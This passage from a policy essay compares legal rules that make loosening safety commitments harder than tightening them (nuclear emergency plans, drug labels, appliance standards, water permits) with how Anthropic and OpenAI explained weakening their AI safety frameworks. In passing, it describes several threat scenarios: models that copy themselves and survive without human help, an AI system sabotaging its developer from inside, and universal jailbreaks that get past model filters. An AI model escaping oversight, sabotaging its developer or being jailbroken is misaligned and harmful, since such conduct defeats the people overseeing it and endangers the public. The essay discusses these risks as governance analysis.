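Some of the extra time probably went into better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could issue a rule after saying only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in response to comments on signs and structures in a Washington park.

These figures make a general collapse of rulemaking unlikely, at least at Interior. They are much weaker evidence that review has no deterrent effect. Congress was giving the department new work, so output might have risen even faster without review. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170 percent, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 28 percent fewer proposals. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they cannot count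 the proposals officials decided not to make. A comparison of two periods also cannot isolate the courts' effect, because the White House and Congress added requirements during the 1970s too.

The choice of department also matters. A study of this design could not include the EPA or the workplace-safety agency, which issue many of the most heavily contested safety rules, because neither existed before 1970. Shapiro's estimate that a major rule takes four to eight years or more is compatible with the Interior figures if a few important rules move slowly while most routine ones do not.

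Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Interior study contradicts the ossification thesis. He had earlier reasoned that an agency would seldom make rules if each took five to ten years and had only an even chance of surviving in court. Pierce would rely on experts on particular agencies to decide how much delay is too much, and many of them consider ossification a serious problem. Their experience is valuable because they may know about rules that an agency quietly gave up on. But they are likely to remember the worst cases, and their testimony cannot show how common those cases are.

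The Interior study leaves an important gap because it started counting only when the department published its first proposal, and so missed any earlier delay. *Handmaidens of the Legislature*, a study of how soon agencies use new powers, finds that they routinely take years, and sometimes decades, to publish a first draft after Congress authorises a rule. Fear of litigation could explain some of that delay, but so could a shortage of staff or a president who does not want the rule.

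Research on court outcomes gives less support to Pierce. Patricia Wald, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, estimated that her court sent back 22 percent of challenged agency decisions, well below the even odds in his example. William Jordan followed 61 rules that the same court returned to agencies between 1985 and 1995. As Yackee and Yackee report, he found only five cases in which the agency ended up achieving none of what it had set out to do. These results should reassure an agency that has already issued a rule, but they don't show how many rules agencies never issued because they expected to lose.

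Other statistical work mainly covers procedures outside the courts. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, compared federal rules from 1983 to 2006 that needed White House review or a special analysis of small businesses with those that did not. The added procedures did not significantly lengthen the process. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a similar result from a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, which found almost no meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took. Officials may hurry the rules that the White House cares about, which would hide some of the delay that review causes.

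Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found that their agencies appeared to issue many rules quickly. They concluded that fears about procedural oversight "may be exaggerated". The survey covers far more agencies than the Interior study but relies on officials' accounts of their own work.

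Agencies do not seem to have replaced rules with informal guidance on a large scale either. Connor Raso compared the two at five federal agencies from 1996 to 2006 and found an average of only 8 significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules. He took the documents from lists on the agencies' websites, so he could have missed informal policies that an agency did not list.

### What the evidence leaves untested

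None of this research isolates the effect of difficult repeal on adoption. The Interior study counts any proposal to change the federal code of regulations, so its total combines repeals with new rules. Wiseman and Wright examine five rollbacks under the first Trump administration and conclude that courts often block repeals. But those cases concern rules that agencies had already adopted, so they cannot show whether anyone declined to adopt a rule because it would be hard to remove.

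A better test would need a reform that made repeal harder without changing the requirements for adoption. Researchers could then see whether agencies adopted fewer rules, or vaguer ones, than similar agencies elsewhere. The 50 states may be the best place to look because their procedures differ.

Even a clear result for agencies might not apply to voluntary commitments. Congress often orders an agency to make a rule, and the officials who make it may be gone before anyone wants to repeal it. A company that writes its own safety policy can decline to make a promise, and if it does make one, it bears the burden of withdrawing it later. The model's prediction that strict exit tests discourage adoption therefore applies more strongly to companies, but the studies of ossification cover only government agencies.

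## Laws that already make loosening harder than tightening

American courts hold repeals and adoptions to the same standard, but Congress and some federal agencies have written rules for particular fields that treat loosening and tightening differently. Two of these rules apply to companies that write and revise their own safety documents, so they are the closest legal models for an AI developer revising its safety framework.

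### Companies that revise their own safety documents

A company that runs a nuclear power reactor in the United States must have an emergency plan, which covers matters such as who takes charge in an accident and how to warn people nearby. The company writes the plan, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes following it a condition of the operating licence. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), the company may change the plan without NRC approval only if its analysis demonstrates that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness, and if the changed plan still meets the NRC's planning standards. The company must report the change within 30 days of putting it into effect.

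A company needs the NRC's approval before making a change that reduces the effectiveness of its emergency plan. In a 2009 notice, the NRC told companies to seek this approval by applying to amend their licences, a formal process in which people affected can ask for a hearing. NRC (2011) revised the emergency-planning rules, which now define a reduction in effectiveness as a change that reduces the company's capability to perform an emergency planning function, such as alerting the public or measuring a release of radiation.

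The company has to give the NRC its reason for the change and explain why the revised plan will still meet the planning standards, which the original plan also had to meet. It does not have to show that the weaker plan is as good as the old one, so a company whose plan exceeds the minimum can give up some of the margin with the NRC's permission. The regulation makes loosening harder mainly by moving the decision from the company to the NRC.

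This partly solves the problem of the chemical company that wants to relax its shutdown promise once a shutdown would be expensive, because the managers who would gain from the change no longer have the final say. But the nuclear company still decides whether its change is a reduction. If it wrongly decides that it isn't, no outsider reviews the change before it takes effect, and the NRC has to catch the mistake from the company's report or during an inspection.

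Drug labels work similarly. Under 21 CFR 314.70 (*Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* in the eCFR), the maker of an approved drug must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes what the agency approved, and it must wait for approval before making most significant label changes. These generally include softening or removing a warning. But the maker may add or strengthen a warning as soon as it has filed the change, and the FDA reviews the new wording afterwards.

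Strengthening a warning still requires evidence. FDA (2008) limited the quicker route to changes that reflect newly acquired information, and required sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm. A needless warning can frighten patients away from a drug they need or bury a serious risk in a long list of trivial ones. The difference in timing makes sense because patients who have not been warned of a real danger may be injured while the FDA deliberates, whereas the agency can have an unjustified warning removed.

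### Limits on what regulators may loosen

Congress has gone much further with household appliances. The Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for more than 60 categories of appliances and equipment. As the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) explains, an "anti-backsliding provision" forbids the department to lower the minimum efficiency or raise the maximum energy use that a standard allows. The standards are meant to save energy rather than lives, but the provision (42 U.S.C. 6295(o)) is an outright ban on loosening, which the department cannot get around with a better explanation or new evidence.

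The department must also review each standard about six years after last revising it, and can only leave it alone or make it stricter. But forecasts of savings change. In 2016, the department estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units of energy over 30 years, and in 2021 it cut the estimate to 0.25. If such a revision showed that a standard already in place was too strict, the department could not loosen it.

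Congress can still loosen a standard, because the provision limits only the department. In 2025 it cancelled three recent revisions to the standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. It did so under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress annul a new rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. A bill that passed the House in February 2026 would let the department itself revoke a standard after receiving a petition and applying a four-part test. The Senate has referred the bill to a committee.

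The Clean Water Act has a more flexible provision, 33 U.S.C. 1342(o). A factory or sewage works needs a permit that limits the pollution it discharges, and when the authorities renew the permit they generally may not weaken limits that an official set by case-by-case judgment or to protect water quality. Congress listed several exceptions:

- the operator has substantially altered the plant
- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the outset
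- the official who wrote the permit made a technical or legal mistake
- events beyond the operator's control make a weaker limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available
- the operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit

A separate section of the Act provides further ways to loosen limits based on water quality. Even when an exception applies, the new limit must meet current national guidelines and must not cause a breach of water-quality standards.

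These exceptions resemble good answers to Justice Breyer's question, "Why did you change?" Each one identifies something that has happened or that officials have learned since they issued the permit. Congress provided that revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so an agency cannot create grounds for weakening a permit by rewriting its own guidance. The exceptions are stricter than Breyer's duty because they do not let an official weaken a permit by accepting the same facts and giving more weight to the operator's costs.

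International human-rights law has a looser version of the same idea. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, governments must work towards rights such as housing and health care as far as their resources allow. In General Comment 3 (1990), the UN committee that monitors the treaty wrote that "deliberately retrogressive measures" require the most careful consideration, and that a government must fully justify them in light of all the rights in the treaty and its use of available resources. The comment interprets the treaty but is not itself binding. It covers only deliberate steps, so it would not cover a fall in living standards during a recession unless the government had chosen it.

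### When the regulator has to justify tightening

The NRC's backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, instead makes tightening harder than loosening. A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to the way a company runs it, that the NRC imposes through a new or altered requirement. Before ordering a backfit, the NRC normally has to find that the change will substantially increase overall protection and that the extra protection justifies the cost. The rule does not require these findings when the NRC relaxes a requirement and lets plants keep following the old one.

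The NRC must order any change to a plant that is needed for adequate protection of the public, whatever the cost. It also needs no cost analysis to make a company comply with existing rules or with the company's own written commitments. The exception for commitments gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise, since the NRC can enforce a promise more easily than it can impose the same measure as a new requirement.

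The argument for the backfit rule is that companies rely on the current rules when they build reactors. A company spends billions of dollars on a reactor that meets those rules, and rebuilding part of it later costs far more than designing it differently would have. This argument is much weaker for a document that the company can rewrite in an afternoon. Together, the backfit rule and the emergency-plan rule make existing arrangements harder to change in either direction, like the switching cost that made the earlier model favour the status quo.

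The NRC now proposes to make some kinds of tightening even harder. A 2025 executive order directed it to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun, and its response is in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026. Under the proposal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission could no longer order changes to a certified design just to make reactors more alike.

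| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What they must show | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency plans, 10 CFR 50.54(q) | A company reduces its plan's effectiveness | The NRC, in advance | The revised plan still meets the planning standards | Changes with criteria of their own elsewhere in the regulations |
| Drug labels, 21 CFR 314.70 | A maker softens or removes a warning | The FDA, in advance | The evidence supports the new label | Minor editorial changes |
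| Appliance efficiency, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o) | The department proposes a weaker standard | Congress | Nothing the department shows is enough | None for weakening a standard |
| Water pollution, 33 U.S.C. 1342(o) | A revised permit contains a weaker limit | The authority that issues the permit | A listed exception applies | Altered plant, new information, mistakes, outside events, equipment that falls short |
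| Social rights, General Comment 3 | A government deliberately moves backwards | The government, with later review by the committee | Careful consideration and full justification | None listed |
| Nuclear backfits, 10 CFR 50.109 | The NRC imposes a new requirement on an existing plant | The NRC | Substantially more protection at a justified cost | Adequate protection, compliance, the company's written commitments |

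### Weaker than what?

To apply any of these rules, someone has to tell loosening from tightening. That is easy when a speed limit rises from 60 to 65, but it was much harder in a dispute over air conditioners, where both sides could claim to be raising the standard.

Congress had set the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners at 10. In January 2001, two days after President George W. Bush took office, the Federal Register published a rule from the outgoing administration that raised the minimum to 13, starting in 2006. The new administration delayed the rule and in 2002 replaced it with a minimum of 12, which was stricter than the existing standard but weaker than the published rule. In Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham (2004), the Second Circuit held that the statute's ban on weakening efficiency standards had applied since the rule's publication, so the Department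 of Energy could not go below 13 even though no manufacturer yet had to meet it.

The NRC's "reduction in effectiveness" test would settle a dispute like this less clearly. Suppose a nuclear company adds ten sirens to its emergency plan, to be installed within two years, and a year later cuts the number to five, having installed none. The regulation defines the plan as the document, including changes the company made on its own, and the document now requires fewer sirens. But a reduction in effectiveness means a loss of capability, and the company can warn as many people as it could before the cut. It might argue that going from no new sirens to five is an improvement.

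The Second Circuit's answer seems better for this case too. If a promise counted only once the company had carried it out, the company could abandon any precaution just before it fell due. NHTSA also repealed its airbag requirement before it took effect, and the Supreme Court still treated the repeal as a revocation. But the Second Circuit's approach lets a departing official bind a successor by publishing an ambitious rule at the last moment, as happened with the air conditioners. This matters a great deal under an absolute ban, but less under the NRC's rule, where the company can still ask for permission.

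In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions on energy and water standards, most of them proposals. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department argued, among other things, that the ban protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, not the stricter ones the department added later. By that reasoning, the department could have cut the air-conditioner standard from 13 back to 10. The argument is hard to reconcile with the 2004 decision, and it would make the ban nearly redundant, since the department cannot override a statute anyway.

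The department also argues that the ban covers only products that the statute itself designates. This is a more plausible reading of the text, but it would leave consumers with less protection for some products merely because of how the department gained authority over them.

A baseline can also slip gradually. If a company may make any change that raises risk by no more than 2 percent, and it measures each change against the previous day's plan, ten changes can raise the risk by about 22 percent. A reviewer can prevent this by measuring every change against the last version that an outsider approved.

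### One clause or the whole plan

A revision often weakens one safeguard and strengthens another, and the rules differ on whether the gain can offset the loss. Under the Clean Water Act, officials compare each limit with its predecessor, so an operator that cuts its mercury discharge cannot use that improvement to justify releasing more lead. The NRC's emergency-plan test is also fairly strict, because losing the capability to perform a single planning function counts as a reduction even if the company performs the others better. General Comment 3 is the most permissive of the three, since a government can defend a cut by citing the totality of the rights in the treaty.

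The NRC's July 2026 proposal would move another of its tests towards the whole-plant approach. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a company needs approval before making a change to its plant that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in important equipment. The proposal would let companies use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Power Magazine reports that these could include the frequency of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radiation, considered alongside safety margins and backup protection.

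People living near the plant should care most about total risk. If two other pumps can do a pump's job, it could become twice as likely to fail without making an accident noticeably more likely. But the total comes from a model, and the company may have left out whatever would cause the next accident. If the company compares safeguards one by one, it may reject some sensible trades, but it relies less on getting the model right.

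Switching to a newer model may increase a plant's calculated safety margin even though the plant itself hasn't changed. The company can then use up the extra margin by removing equipment or running the reactor harder. The NRC wants to let companies with a suitable quality-control programme change some methods of analysis without prior approval, because it considers modern methods more realistic. It may well be right, but anyone judging whether a change loosens protection should calculate the risk before and after with the same method.

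An older change to the rules for handling nuclear fuel traded one type of protection for another. Plant operators had to hold drills for an accidental chain reaction in stored fuel and have alarms to detect one. In the 1980s and 1990s, many asked for exemptions. In 1997, the NRC's staff concluded that such an accident was unlikely given the plants' existing controls, and the following year the commission let operators do without most of these arrangements if they kept their stored fuel well short of a chain reaction. The usual limit allows the fuel to produce at most 95 neutrons for every 100 it loses, and the operator has to show this with 95 percent confidence.

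Someone who counts safeguards would say the NRC loosened its rules, because a plant using the alternative is less able to detect an accident and respond to it, but someone who looks at the chance of harm might disagree, because the fuel limits make the accident very unlikely. If an engineer miscalculates how the fuel will behave, however, the limit based on that calculation may not work, while an alarm still would. A company that replaces a safeguard should therefore explain both how well the substitute normally works and what would happen if it failed.

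### When the rule stays the same and the risk rises

People can also lose protection without anyone changing a rule. The NRC's test for emergency plans applies when a company changes its plan. If the population around a plant doubles, the same sirens and roads have to serve twice as many people, but the company has made no change that it must analyse.

Regulators can deal with this by tying a rule to the facts it depends on. The NRC separately requires companies to maintain the effectiveness of their plans, and to update their estimates of evacuation times when population growth would lengthen the longest one by 25 percent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. The fuel-handling alternative has a similar safeguard. The staff based its 1997 conclusion on fuel containing no more than 5 percent uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, so the commission wrote that limit into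 the alternative. The industry now wants to use fuel of up to about 10 percent. The alternative doesn't cover fuel above the limit, so plants that want to use it must return to the alarms and drills, obtain an exemption, or wait for the NRC to revise the rule, which it proposes to do.

This is a useful model for loosening any rule whose danger seems small. Whoever loosens the rule can write down the assumption behind that judgment and provide for the old rule to return if the assumption stops being true.

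### Whether these rules work

There is little evidence that any of these rules makes people safer than a neutral rule would. Nuclear emergencies are so rare that accident figures cannot show whether the emergency-plan test has prevented harm. A comparison would need similar plants under different tests, but every American reactor is under the same test.

There is better evidence about the drawbacks of such laws. The NRC cites the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia as a case where companies had to seek approval for changes that may not have affected safety. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission wanted to remove "unnecessary conservatism". The commission was writing under an executive order to reduce such burdens, so it had reason to emphasise them. But requiring approval whenever a change might be a reduction will predictably lead to unnecessary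 applications.

The NRC's proposal would also give companies more flexibility to change their emergency plans, according to Power Magazine, while still requiring reasonable assurance that they can protect the public. Regulators could go further and check only whether a new plan meets the minimum, without comparing it with the old one. This would avoid most arguments about baselines, but it would also let a company give up everything above the minimum without asking anyone. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

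The ban on weaker appliance standards seems to constrain the government. It determined the outcome of the air-conditioner case, and members of the House have tried in three successive Congresses to let the department revoke standards, which they would hardly need to do if the department could already weaken them. But opponents of strict standards have other options. Two of the department's 2025 actions have already ended regulation of the product categories they covered. Officials can also delay when the ban starts to apply to a new standard. The department signed four new standards in 2016 but published them in January 2020 only because a federal court had ordered it to.

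Officials who cannot lower a standard can still make the next increase harder. In July 2026 the department proposed to treat a stricter standard as worthwhile only if it cut a product's energy use by 10 percent or saved at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. The Congressional Research Service applied an earlier, lower threshold of 0.3 quadrillion to 26 standards completed between 2013 and 2017. That threshold would have blocked 14 of them, but those 14 accounted for only 8 percent of the energy saved.

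The department is also far behind on its reviews. In 2021 it reported 33 overdue rulemakings, roughly half its inventory, and 25 of them had missed the deadline for periodic review. The backlog is weak evidence that officials hesitate to adopt standards they can never relax, because the department has struggled to meet its deadlines since the early 1990s and says a single revision typically takes at least three years.

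## How AI developers have explained weaker safety commitments

When an AI developer weakens its safety framework, it usually publishes some reasons along with the new text, so outsiders can ask what a judge would ask of an agency. Did the developer acknowledge the change? Did it give reasons, and did those reasons address the ones behind the old commitment? Does the new policy contradict the developer's earlier findings? Unlike an agency's decision, though, the developer's can't be sent back by a court for a better explanation.

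Since September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published each version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a log of the changes. In February 2026 it withdrew the policy's central promise.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The third level, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025 but left the higher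 levels largely undefined.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks every developer should take. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that each developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plans include security research, central records of its AI development and published risk reports. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

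Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close to having such a model.

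Anthropic kept its existing precautions and promised to maintain or improve on ASL-3. It withdrew a promise about future models, much as the Department of Energy tried to withdraw an air-conditioner standard that manufacturers did not yet have to meet. It also added duties, including a risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. Someone judging the policy as a whole could count these duties in its favour, but they give the public more information without committing Anthropic to stop.

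### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) began its explanation of the change with its hopes for the original policy. The policy was supposed to force the company to build safeguards in time and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to handle alone.

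Anthropic thought its policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union had started requiring developers to publish frameworks.

The thresholds had worked less well because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic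 cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

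Anthropic's explanation is a fairly full answer to Justice Breyer's question, "Why did you change?" The company stated its old reasons and reported how each had turned out. But in 2023 it had already expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, so that difficulty is a weak reason to abandon the promise. The failure of governments to step in is a better reason, because Anthropic had hoped they would.

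Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. It did not discuss a more obvious alternative of keeping the pledge until a competitor actually went ahead without safeguards. In State Farm, NHTSA lost partly because it had ignored an obvious alternative to repeal.

### Karnofsky's account and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy already included the option of waiting. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had included a specific warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and admitted that readers could easily have thought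 Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop.

This helps Anthropic answer the charge that it broke an absolute promise, but it makes the timing harder to justify. If the company already had a way out, it could have waited until it needed to use it. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Acting early is sensible in one respect, because a company with a finished model waiting for release would be more tempted to find reasons for a change.

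But some of the more demanding requirements were already close to applying. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported on its policy updates page that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked. NHTSA had also reconsidered its passive-restraint rule as the first deadline approached.

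A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that the old policy had made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that the company's power to change the policy was a separate matter. This seems to be an accurate reading of version 2.2. Anthropic's difficulty with the biology tests shows a different weakness in the old pledge, because a clear condition is of limited use if nobody can tell when a model meets it.

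*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. It concludes that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also welcomes the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI's conclusion assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise when keeping it would have hurt the company. If so, the public lost less than it seems. But breaking a written promise is embarrassing, which might have kept Anthropic to its word in a close case.

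Anthropic acknowledged the change, but more clearly in the policy than in the announcement. In the policy, it described what the previous version had committed it to and why it was taking a different approach. The announcement does not contain the word "pause", and its closing summary lists what the company strengthened, added and separated, but not what it removed. In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. A court applying *Fox* would still find that Anthropic knew it was changing course.

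The company has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it to. Later that month it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The policy changes listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern thresholds, redactions, the dates that reports cover, and reviews, but not the unconditional pledge.

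### When the reason is what competitors do

If a developer says the danger is smaller than it had thought, outsiders can test that claim by repeating its evaluations or asking for its evidence. The claim also contradicts the developer's earlier judgment, so even the *Fox* majority would probably ask it to explain the difference.

A developer that says its competitors did not follow its lead can accept that the danger is as large as ever while claiming that its own restraint achieves less than it had hoped. The EPA argued similarly when it said that eliminating emissions from American vehicles would hardly affect the global temperature. Anthropic went further, suggesting that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone.

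This argument holds only if one developer's stopping would raise the risk from the others by enough to outweigh the risk it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with its next model. The chance that at least one does so is about 7.8 percent, and it falls to about 5.9 percent if one developer stops. To offset that reduction, the risk from each of the other three would have to rise to about 2.7 percent. That could happen if the research and example of the developer that stopped had been making the others safer. Anthropic may have such an effect, but it gave no estimate of its size.

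The argument is more persuasive for some dangers than for others. If Claude refuses to help a terrorist, an equally capable rival model might, so a pause by Anthropic alone might prevent little. But if the danger is that Anthropic's own model sabotages the company's work, a reckless competitor adds a second danger without reducing the first. Anthropic's refusal to commit unilaterally applies to both kinds of risk.

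Every developer can justify dropping its pledge by saying that it expects the others to go ahead. If they all do so, each one's decision confirms the others' expectations. Any company relying on this argument should therefore provide some evidence about its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic had mixed evidence, since it credited its main rivals with copying its framework and said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its case was mostly a prediction that competitors would not hold back later, so summarizing it as "our competitors did not follow" would overstate it.

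Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to produce some of this evidence. If the company judges the overall risk from the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

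### Smaller revisions

Anthropic's earlier revisions relied more on estimates of the danger. Its first policy automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3.

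This is a good short answer to Breyer's question because Anthropic gave the old reason and explained why it no longer holds. But Anthropic did not say what it had learned about the threat, so outsiders could not judge whether it was right.

The same revision lengthened one of the maximum intervals between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Relaxing a rule just after breaking it invites suspicion, but Anthropic had learned something from trying to follow the rule, and it disclosed the breach.

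In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This justifies a different structure but does not address the likely purpose of the old commitment, which was to have the next tests ready before anyone needed them. Anthropic recorded the removal in the changelog but mentioned only the replacement in the summary on its updates page.

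Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. Until then, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders generally. On its updates page, Anthropic describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

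Anthropic gave a substantive reason for weakening its commitment. The biological danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's filters on almost any request, than from theft. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The other scenario it considered was an AI system sabotaging its developer from inside, which does not usually involve stealing the model's weights.

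This explains why protection against insiders might be unnecessary, but not why Anthropic had previously thought it necessary. The company had clarified which attackers the standard covered as recently as October 2024. Jailbreaks may be more likely than theft, but the reasoning doesn't account for the fact that Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but cannot retrieve stolen weights once copies are circulating.

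OpenAI gave a different kind of reason when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, and barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any of them after safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and reserved the framework for dangers that met criteria such as severity. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

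OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. The revision does not clearly contradict that rating, because OpenAI could move the risk to another policy without considering it harmless. But rules about how customers may use a model do not replace a limit on which models the company may release. To address the reasons for the old policy, OpenAI would have to explain why it no longer needed that limit.

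### The revisions under the three tests

The table shows how these explanations would probably fare if a court reviewed them under the same three tests as the truck speed limit.

| Revision | Main reason given | Fox majority | Why-change duty | Heightened scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: self-copying trigger becomes a checkpoint | Less dangerous than assumed | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
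| Anthropic, March 2025: no duty to define the next level's tests | Simpler structure | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | Other policies cover it | Probably passes | Uncertain | Fails |
| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | They add little risk | Probably passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| Anthropic, February 2026: unconditional pledge withdrawn | Competitors, unclear thresholds, no government help | Probably passes | Probably passes | Fails |

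All five revisions would probably pass the majority's test, but they would fail heightened scrutiny because neither company showed that the new text protects people as well as the old. The security and next-level-test revisions would also fail the why-change duty. Anthropic gave a rational reason for each but did not properly answer the reasons for the old commitment. The self-copying and pledge revisions would meet that duty.

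Whether the February 2026 revision passes the majority's test depends partly on reliance on the earlier pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, in a passage from his November 2026 essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Some of these recruits may have turned down other jobs partly because of the pledge, but Anthropic's announcement does not discuss them. A court would probably excuse the omission because the company's repeated warnings that it would revise the policy weaken their claim.

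The change to the pledge was the most consequential of the five, and it has one of the fullest explanations. Anthropic defended two narrower changes, to security and testing, less well. A duty to explain why a rule is changing would therefore have improved the published reasons for those two, but it probably would not have kept the pledge in place. These are only five revisions, four of them by one company that publishes its changelog, so they cannot show how well developers usually explain such changes.

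A developer might find it easier to satisfy stricter scrutiny later, once it has results to show. Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with non-binding public goals and promises to grade itself on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. This suggests that non-binding goals can produce real work, though Anthropic judged its own success and had been moderately confident from the start that it would meet the goal.

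### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. Some cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

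Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sharon Li, and Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, graded against an absolute standard and gave written reasons. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

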